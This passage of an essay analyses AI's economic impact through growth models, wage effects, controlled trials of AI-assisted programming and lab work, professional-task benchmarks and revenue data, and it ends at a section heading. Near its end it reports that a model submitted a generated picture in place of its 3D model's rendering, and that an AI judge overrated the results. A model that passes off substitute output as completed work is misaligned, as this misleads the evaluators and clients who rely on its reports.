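The last column is optimistic because it assumes that a laid-off bookkeeper can nurse as well as a nurse. The middle column is pessimistic for the long run because the bookkeeper would eventually find other work. Both columns show that unlimited ability in a small field has a small effect on the economy. If AI made everything free in an industry that accounts for 2% of total spending, the economy would grow once, by 2% to 4%. This formalizes Hanson's point about the country that sells mathematical advice.

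The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, a commentary from Oxford, uses a simpler version of the argument. Manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. The weak-link model predicts an even smaller gain. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by 11% if other inputs stayed fixed and by 13% if workers could move between industries. The commentary's figure is higher because it in effect values twice as many contracts and loans at their old prices, although they would be worth less once they were plentiful. It is pessimistic because it assumes AI will do little in construction, care and hospitality, which is reasonable for today's models but not for AI that can also control capable robots.

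The elasticity matters as much as the share. In general, with other inputs fixed and *σ* below 1, unlimited automated output multiplies total output by

$$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

If AI automates 90% of tasks, the model limits the rise in output to a factor of about 2 when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.25, 10 when it is 0.5 and 1,000 when it is 0.75. Nobody can measure this elasticity for an economy in which AI does most of the work. It is probably higher over long periods than over short ones, because people find ways around bottlenecks. If judges are scarce, for example, more people may settle or use private arbitration. Forecasts that apply an elasticity estimated from a few years of data to several decades may therefore exaggerate how much bottlenecks matter.

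### How fast the gain arrives

The table gives the size of the gain but not how long it takes. The same tenfold gain would mean explosive growth of 26% a year if the economy achieved it in ten years, but a long boom with growth of 4.7% a year if it took fifty.

Growth would also speed up over those fifty years. Suppose AI automates another 1.8% of all tasks each year until it has automated 90%, with an elasticity of 0.5 and other inputs fixed. Growth starts at 1.8% a year and ends at about 18%, because each year's automation removes a larger share of the tasks that still limit production. Output takes 28 years to double for the first time, but the last doubling takes less than six. Growth would average 2.4% a year over the first 25 years, and an economist at that point could reasonably conclude that AI was a normal technology.

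Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this dependence on timing precise in a 2019 paper on AI and growth. If AI automates a constant share of the tasks not yet automated each year, growth need not speed up. In the example above, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year gives steady growth of about 2% a year, even though machines eventually do nearly everything. This could describe much of the past two centuries, in which people mechanised farming, weaving and calculation one after another without a lasting rise in growth.

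A 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti applies similar reasoning to American history. In their account, automation raises growth mainly by transferring tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They project that growth will accelerate, but only slowly, because the tasks left to people hold back output even after machines have taken over most of the others. This projection is reliable only if the past pace of automation is a good guide to the future. If the hardest tasks are automated as quickly as METR's trend suggests, the projection will be too slow. But licensing rules and slow reorganisation could keep automation close to its past pace even if AI models could do more.

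### When automation becomes complete

The models that predict explosive growth remove the last weak link. If machines can do every task, including building more machines, output is proportional to the amount of capital:

$$Y = A\,K, \qquad g_K = i\,A - \delta$$

Here *i* is the share of output that people invest and *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year. In an ordinary economy, growth from investment alone fades because each additional machine has fewer workers to operate it. In this one, adding machines also adds labour, so growth can continue even if *A*, output per unit of capital, never rises.

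Whether growth is explosive depends on *A*. In many rich economies, capital is worth about three years of output, so *A* is about a third. If people invest a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows by about 3% a year. For it to grow by 30%, *A* would have to be 1.4, meaning that each dollar of capital produces $1.40 of output a year, about four times as much as today. A chip that does an office worker's job could plausibly produce that much, but it would be much harder for a steelworks or a house.

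Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if *A* also keeps improving, growth in the fully automated economy rises without limit. If machines also do all the research, and a condition like the one for a self-sustaining feedback loop in AI research holds for the whole economy, output could in principle become infinite at a finite date. Infinite output is impossible, so something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration.

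Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make the fullest case that growth could become about ten times faster. One of the three causes they identify is that an economy could increase its AI workforce by investing, as it does with machines. If doubling the machines and workers would double output with existing ideas, and the larger workforce also finds more new ideas, then output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In earlier centuries, the same process worked through population, as better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, but it weakened when richer families began to have fewer children.

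AI workers would also multiply much faster than people. A human workforce rarely grows by more than a percent or two a year and takes two decades to train, whereas a company can run another copy of a trained model as soon as it has the chips. The remaining cause is a burst of growth during automation, as in the tenfold gain over ten years. This burst requires machines to take over most tasks, though not necessarily all, within a short time.

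Erdil and Besiroglu evaluate nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI systems behave as intended, and slow automation. They conclude that none decisively rules it out, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Regulation could keep AI out of whole sectors, as it already does in parts of law. Firms may not hand over important work to systems they can't control. It is also unclear how much more a superhuman worker would be worth than a very good human one, since a flawless accountant may not save a company much more than a competent one.

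Land and energy are a different kind of obstacle because AI workers cannot do without them. The weak-link formula shows roughly how much they matter. With an elasticity of 0.5, an input that takes 5% of spending and cannot grow limits output to 20 times its starting level, however much the other inputs grow. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach that limit in about eleven years. A fixed supply of land therefore doesn't rule out a decade of explosive growth, although growth would slow well before the limit. Energy is less of a constraint because people can build more power stations, but they would have to build them much faster than they do now.

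Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model describes an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which growth can continue without. As computing power expands, firms automate all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows with the supply of computing power, so growth is explosive only if that supply can keep expanding at an explosive rate.

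In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, tasks differ in complexity and machines gradually master more complex ones. If the complexity of human work has a limit, machines eventually reach it and automate all of it. If enough valuable work is always too complex for machines, people never run out of tasks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews this model and several others and concludes that forecasts of output after AGI are "radically assumption-sensitive". In one of the other models, Tom Davidson finds that automating AI research alone leads to explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

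Complete automation is also a much stronger condition than AGI as usually defined, which covers only cognitive work. Suppose that everything people do at a computer accounts for a third of spending, and that AGI makes all of it free. According to the table, output would rise by 50% to 125%. If this took ten years, growth would be 4% to 8% a year, which would be among the biggest booms any rich country has had, but still far below 30%. Going further would require robots as versatile as the AI, and AGI might speed up their development. These models are therefore consistent with Altman's original sequence, in which AGI has a limited effect when it arrives and a much larger one later, though even the initial effect could double the size of the economy.

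### Checking AI's work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose that human verification would remain the weak link once AI can do nearly everything else. People would still have to check whether an AI agent did the right thing and take responsibility if it did not. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps growing.

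Acemoglu's own experience with dictation software is a small example of this. He began using the speech recognition program Dragon in 1997, after he developed problems with his hands. Inc. Russia reports that a recent version had a claimed accuracy of 99%, but the remaining errors could change the meaning of a sentence, so he still had to reread every letter even though the program did nearly all the typing.

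The time people spend checking AI work limits the productivity gains. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write, and checking an AI draft takes one hour. If 80% of drafts are good enough and the person writes the other reports from scratch, each report takes an average of three hours of human work, so the person can produce about 3.3 times as many. If 99% are good enough, the average falls to 1.1 hours and the person can produce about nine times as many. Even if every draft were good enough, the limit would be ten times as many unless the person checked faster or stopped checking every report.

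Firms already leave much human work unchecked. If a check costs $100 and an undetected mistake costs $10,000, skipping the check is cheaper once fewer than 1% of reports contain such a mistake. Verification would then stop being a weak link as AI became more reliable. Catalini and colleagues warn that a firm counts only the damage it pays for. If customers or the public bear nine tenths of the cost of a mistake, the firm will skip the check whenever the error rate is below 10%. They therefore want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm, along with insurance for the work of AI systems.

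They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing its routine parts first, and AI is taking over those parts. Experts are also turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that may replace them. Using AI to check AI doesn't fully solve the problem, since two systems with similar training can miss the same mistakes. If two checkers each miss a tenth of errors independently, one error in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same errors, one in ten still does.

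This theory fits the early pattern of adoption fairly well. Catalini and colleagues point out that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They also claim that verification strictly limits the value an economy can get from AI, but this follows only if people have to do the checking and can't get much faster at it. Programs already do much of the checking in mathematics and coding. Even a strict limit can leave room for large gains, as the tenfold example shows.

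The need to verify AI's work isn't really an argument for slow change, either. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, and worry that competition will push firms into using systems nobody has properly checked. Measured output would then rise while hidden mistakes accumulated. If they are right, GDP could suggest that AI had changed the world more than expected, even though much of the additional output was worth little.

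### Wages

An economy can become much richer while wages fall, so one can infer little about how most people would live from the models' output predictions alone. Weak links tend to be good for wages because, when AI makes some tasks cheap, spending moves to the tasks that remain scarce, and people earn their income from those.

The weak-link model can also show what happens to wages, if one assumes that firms can buy as many machines as they want at a fixed price and that workers can move freely between tasks. Let *W* be the wage and *c* the cost of a machine that does one worker's job, both measured in goods and as multiples of the starting wage. With an elasticity of 0.5 and some tasks still left to people,

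$$\sqrt{W} = \frac{1 - s\sqrt{c}}{1-s}$$

If a machine costs a quarter of the starting wage, the results are:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage compared with the start |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 50% | 2.25 times |
| 90% | about 30 times |
| 100% | 0.25 times |

The wage keeps rising as long as production needs people for something, because everything else depends on that work. Once machines can do the last task, a worker can't earn more than a machine costs to do the same job, and the wage falls to a quarter of its starting level. In a real economy, the last tasks would not all disappear on the same day, and many workers could not move to them. A translator who can't learn another job has to compete with machines as soon as they can translate, even if average wages are still rising.

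The supply of machines may not keep up with automation, either. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which pushes workers into fewer tasks, and investment, which adds machines and makes the remaining human work more valuable. If automation gets too far ahead, wages can fall long before all tasks are automated. Suppose an economy in their model has enough machines to match half its workforce and can't build more. The wage peaks about 24% above its starting level when machines can do 18% of tasks, and falls back to where it started when they can do a third. Rapid progress in AI software during a chip shortage would have a similar effect.

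In Restrepo's model, wages end up equal to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes computing power that could earn $5 elsewhere, no firm will pay more than $5 for that hour. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. Wages don't have to fall, though. If output rose a hundredfold while wages only doubled, labour's share would drop from two thirds to just over 1%, but workers could buy twice as much.

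The rest of the income would go to whoever owned the machines, the land and other scarce inputs. Ruan cites work by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo, who find that automation can increase wealth inequality because owners of capital receive a larger share of the gains. The growth models therefore don't show whether most people would benefit from explosive growth, which would depend on who owned the capital, or on whether governments taxed it and distributed the proceeds.

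Acemoglu has one of the lowest productivity forecasts, but he is also among the most worried about full automation. According to The Logic's *Any huge productivity boom from AI will take longer than tech expects*, he said that if developers do achieve AGI, it would be "goodbye to democracy, goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs". In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (2026), he argues that developers should turn away from excessive automation and build AI that makes workers better at their jobs. One of his examples is a tool that identifies which parts of a lesson pupils have not understood and suggests how the teacher could group the class.

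The weak-link model gives a reason for this preference other than fairness. Once AI has made half of all tasks free, improving it at those tasks adds nothing to output, but doubling what people can achieve in the other half doubles output. This argument holds only while production needs people, so an AI lab that expects to automate the other half soon has little reason to build tools for teachers.

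## Controlled experiments on AI at work

Acemoglu's forecast depends on a 27% saving in labour costs, which he took from experiments in which people did a task with or without AI. In the best of these experiments, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks. The two groups then differ only by chance in skill, motivation and the difficulty of their work. With enough people or tasks, these differences average out, so any large difference in results is probably due to AI.

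Without a control group, researchers have to guess what would have happened without AI. Epoch AI estimated how long engineers would have needed to produce their output on one software project without AI, but warned that its results "fall short of causal evidence". Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different, rather than writing the same code more slowly.

A randomized experiment measures the effect of a particular tool on a particular task at the time. If AI halves the time a clerk needs to write a letter, an experiment can measure the minutes saved, but it can't show whether the employer will send more letters or employ fewer clerks, or what next year's model will do.

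### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Early studies mostly found that AI made people more productive. In a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among less experienced agents. The company introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random, so the comparison is somewhat weaker than a randomised one. In an experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers with an AI tool built a simple web server in 56% less time than those without it.

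Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that a basic web server is unlike most software work, and that the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. For their own trial at METR, they recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, which took two hours on average. Something close to a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and measured the effect as

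$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

The programmers took 19% longer with AI, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without it took 119. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Screen recordings show that programmers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the programmers knew their projects too well to need much help, and that the models struggled with large codebases and their unwritten conventions. Inexperience with Cursor is a less likely explanation, because programmers who had used it before were slowed down by a similar amount. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from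 2% to 39%, so the effect could have been very small. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results the following February (METR 2026).

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
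|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' estimate after the first trial | −20% |
| Measured in the first trial | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Both intervals for the second trial include zero. METR also considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. A cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

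Leaving out a few tasks can hide a large effect. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Suppose a programmer has one such task and ten others that take two hours each with or without AI. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the programmer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR now thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it can't say by how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore poor evidence about programmers today, though it remains good evidence about one group of experts using the tools of early 2025. METR has since tried methods without random assignment. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of coding sessions by seven METR staff. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the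 eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic that AI had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code today is as good and as concise as one written before 2025. The first METR trial gives a reason to doubt this. Programmers using AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, but took longer to finish.

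### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of AI in laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI could help beginners with tasks they had never done. It gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. They received safety training but no instructions. Half could use the internet but not language models, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

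Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial couldn't have detected even a fairly large effect. The 95% interval for the models' effect runs from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Results for the separate steps look better for AI. In cell culture, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and those who succeeded with models did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and people with models were more likely to reach all but one of them. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from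 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Participants who relied on them ordered materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

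When the trial took place, models already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. That knowledge was evidently not enough to make beginners competent technicians in eight weeks. The trial is weaker evidence about what AI could do for trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and are better able to notice a wrong sequence.

### Whole pieces of work

The studies by METR and by Hong and colleagues measured how people performed when given AI. Two benchmarks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, instead compare the work of an AI system that does the whole job itself with a professional's work. They come closer to testing AI as a drop-in remote worker, but they don't measure what a person and an AI could achieve together.

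For GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI chose 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled results from models and people. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

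*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. Each project includes the original brief, the client's files and the finished work. The projects took people 29 hours and cost $633 on average, though half took no more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators decide whether an AI system's version is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch in October 2025, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

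The score has since risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The centre had announced 16.1% for Fable 5 in its newsletter *AISN #76* in July 2026. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that this figure covered only 218 of the projects and would have been 14.6% if the rest had been counted as failures.

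Better models account for only part of the increase. The first systems had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until they improved or the project reached its spending limit, which was $150 for Fable 5. If every project reached that limit, each acceptable result would cost about $950, well above the average price of a human freelancer. The true cost is lower because many projects stay below the limit, but a client would still have to find the one good result among about six.

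### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks supply all the necessary information at the start, and neither lets the AI system ask the client questions. They differ mainly in the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing that produces work such as reports and spreadsheets. The index's designers needed projects that evaluators could judge in a web browser, which favoured 3D models, video, product design and music. Language models are weaker at these, and the Linux computers they use can't run some of the standard software, including Photoshop.

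Brand and Burnham also mention that projects on the index take people much longer, but length doesn't seem to explain the models' failures. The Center for AI Safety later found that the models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. This makes it harder to extend METR's time horizons to all remote work.

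The scoring probably widens the gap too. A floor plan with one wrong wall counts as a complete failure on the index, even though a freelancer could correct it and save most of a day's work. On GDPval, a model can win if its report is the better of two, even if a client would have paid for neither. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do worse when the instructions leave out some of the context, as real instructions often do.

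More recent models still fail more than half of another set of professional tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, at 45.9% of 122 tasks from 55 areas of industry. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. These percentages don't measure the share of jobs that AI could take over. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with perfect scores on GDPval and the index would change how people work rather than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

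### Reliability over many steps

Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does every time the "capability-reliability gap". This gap could matter a lot for long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is *pⁿ*, which falls as *n* grows.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
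|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |

A small improvement in the reliability of each step makes a large difference to the whole task. Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the chance of completing a 20-step task, and makes a 100-step task possible some of the time.

But the formula assumes that nobody notices a mistake before the end. Agents can run a program, see that it fails and repair it. If an agent catches and corrects a share *c* of its errors, the chance of success becomes

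$$\left[1-(1-p)(1-c)\right]^n$$

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and fixes four fifths of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99% right. Both finish 82% of 20-step tasks. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work raised its win rate on GDPval by five percentage points, and the critic agent improved results on the Remote Labor Index. Results on the index show no sign that errors accumulate as projects get longer, though length is measured in hours of human work, which is only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent takes.

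The gains from correction depend on whether an agent can recognise its own mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe the tests behind Narayanan's finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. They gave 15 models 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each model did every task five times under the same conditions. One of their measures is

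$$C = \text{average over tasks of } (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

where *p̂* is the share of runs in which the model succeeded at a task. A task it always completes or always fails scores 1, and a task it completes half the time scores 0. Four successes out of five score only 0.36. Consistency on this measure was still low even for the newest models, and small models were often as consistent as large ones. The gains in overall reliability came mostly from the customer-service tasks, with hardly any improvement on GAIA.

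The models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, which supports the case for error correction. But many were sensitive to wording, so a model could succeed with "cancel my subscription" and then fail with "end my plan". Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. A model that succeeds 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an employer can't use those scores to decide which answers to check.

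Rabanser and colleagues tested only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so their results may not hold for the best commercial agents. Their distinction between assistance and automation is likely to outlast those results. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be very useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds without supervision, since noticing a mistake later doesn't recover the money. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in the customer-service tests.

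### Results that go out of date

These trials all tested models that developers have since replaced. Participants in the biology trial finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. If time horizons double every four months, they nearly tripled between those dates and had grown about 13-fold since August 2025 by the end of November 2026. Beginners would not necessarily succeed 13 times as often now, because some of their difficulties were physical. But better models might stop producing wrong DNA sequences. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

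A programmer from METR's first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone who cited the result three months later would be making a mistake. This is too strict for some of the findings. The size of the slowdown depended on the tools of early 2025, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed had at least as much to do with people as with the tools. That misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate how much AI has helped them, including those at Anthropic.

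Benchmarks are easier to repeat than trials, since nobody has to recruit new workers for each model. But benchmarks still need human judges, who are slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge that it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to discover this.

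METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, which would produce results sooner and might persuade more programmers to work without AI for a while. Another option is to assign everyone the same tasks, so that participants can't hold any back. But this would bring back the weakness Becker and colleagues saw in the early studies, because most programming work is unlike a task that any programmer can start without preparation.

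## Records of adoption and of what firms produce with AI

Trials measure how AI affects recruited participants on tasks that suit a trial. Records of ordinary use cover far more people, but readers can easily confuse whether someone uses AI at all, how many working hours they use it for, and how their output changes. An accountant who asks a chatbot one question counts as a user for that week, even if AI helped her for five minutes out of forty hours and her clients' tax returns look exactly as they would have without it.

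### How many people and firms use AI

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after its release. That is roughly one in seven people in the world, but the count includes personal uses such as children's homework and holiday planning.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. The bureau changed its question before this period, so comparisons with older figures are misleading. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI in early 2031, though adoption rarely grows at a constant rate. Every firm has equal weight in this share, so a plumbing business with three employees counts as much as a bank.

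Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and linked their answers to detailed lists of tasks. In 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but usually fewer than half do. Some people use it for many more tasks than others who do similar work, and ratings of how exposed a job is to AI explain only about half of the variation between workers. One would expect such uneven use early in a technology's spread, when individuals are trying things out and few employers have redesigned jobs around it.

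The largest companies are further along in adopting AI. In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on their profits before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

The share can stay flat while AI's effect grows, because a company whose gain from AI rose from 1% of profits to 5% would count the same in both years. Profits are also a poor guide to output. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time, competition may force firms to pass the saving on to clients, leaving profits where they were. Still, the 37% share should have risen if the companies that took up agents during the year had quickly profited from them.

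### Hours of use and hours saved

Use looks much smaller in hours than in people. The slides for Narayanan's talk on AI as normal technology set the 40% of American adults who used generative AI against the 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in which they used it. He put the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which fits a gain of 25% in each assisted hour:

$$\text{gain} \approx \text{share of hours assisted} \times \text{gain per assisted hour}$$

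$$0.005 \times 0.25 = 0.00125, \qquad 0.035 \times 0.25 = 0.00875$$

If AI instead saves a quarter of the time on a task, people get a third more done in each assisted hour, and the upper figure becomes about 1.2%. Either way, the gain is small because people use AI for few hours. Doubling the time AI saves on each task would increase the gain no more than doubling how often people use it.

Bick, Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly online survey of working-age Americans. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, gives the total time saved as a share of all hours worked, including hours worked by people who never use AI. This share rose from 1.62% in the first quarter of 2025 to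 2.16% in the first quarter of 2026.

Taken literally, this means that work which now takes 100 hours would have taken about 102.2 without generative AI, so AI has raised output per hour by about 2.2%. That is two and a half times Narayanan's upper figure. If the gain in each assisted hour is still 25%, AI must now assist about 8.6% of working hours. But only about half a percentage point of the 2.2% gain came in the latest year, so annual productivity growth can reflect only that half point.

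Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% of labour costs after ten years (a 27% saving on 4.6% of tasks). Workers in the survey already report saving more than that, so either his forecast is too low or they overestimate their savings.

There is good reason to doubt the workers' self-reports, since the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. The writer Dror Poleg points out that self-reports can err in both directions, because people may not notice small savings, and that the series is too short to show a full economic cycle. Saved time also doesn't necessarily become extra output, since someone who finishes a report an hour early may go home instead of starting the next one. If people put half of the saved hours back into work of the same value, the gain falls to 1.1%.

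### What customers pay

Payment records don't rely on anyone's memory, and a company that keeps paying for AI presumably expects something in return. The usual measure of these payments is the run rate, a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Hanson argued in Overcoming Bias in November that AI firms' revenue from customers "has plateaued", at a level far too low to justify what the industry spends. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale that month allows a test of this claim for one of the two largest sellers of AI.

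| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Change from the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +145% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | +47% |

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports the second-quarter and half-year figures, and the first-quarter figure is the difference between them. The third-quarter figure is from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Growth slowed in the third quarter even in dollars, as the quarterly increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. It picked up again in October, when Anthropic's run rate rose 14%, from $71 billion to $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). The run rate had therefore not levelled off, though a single month may be unusually good and Anthropic warns that its growth "may not be sustainable".

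Fortune (2026) gives an earlier run rate of $47 billion for May. That figure appeared before the prospectus, but it is close to the second quarter's revenue, which comes to $46 billion a year. OpenAI's figures are harder to trust. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Press reports in mid-August had put the run rate at just over $40 billion. A rise of around 70% in six weeks seems unlikely, so the two figures may be for different dates or include different things.

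The evidence better supports Hanson's view on spending. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and has committed to spending about $900 billion on computing. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $90 billion a year, more than its revenue run rate in October. The company can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it.

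The prospectus also shows that the number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in the year to September. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) adds that about 250 of them spent $10 million or more. Kahawatungu reports a net revenue retention of around 900%, which means that the customers of a year earlier were now paying about nine times as much. That is strong evidence of deeper use, since a firm that only wanted to say it had adopted AI could have kept its first subscription.

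However, The Business Times attributes the growth particularly to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the revenue is better evidence about programming than about office work in general. Revenue also measures what firms spend on AI, not what they produce with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The number of code changes each developer submitted rose by a factor of 1.7 over the same period, so the cost of AI per change rose more than tenfold. If other customers are like this one, Anthropic's revenue can multiply several times while its customers' output less than doubles.

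### A software company that set out to double its output

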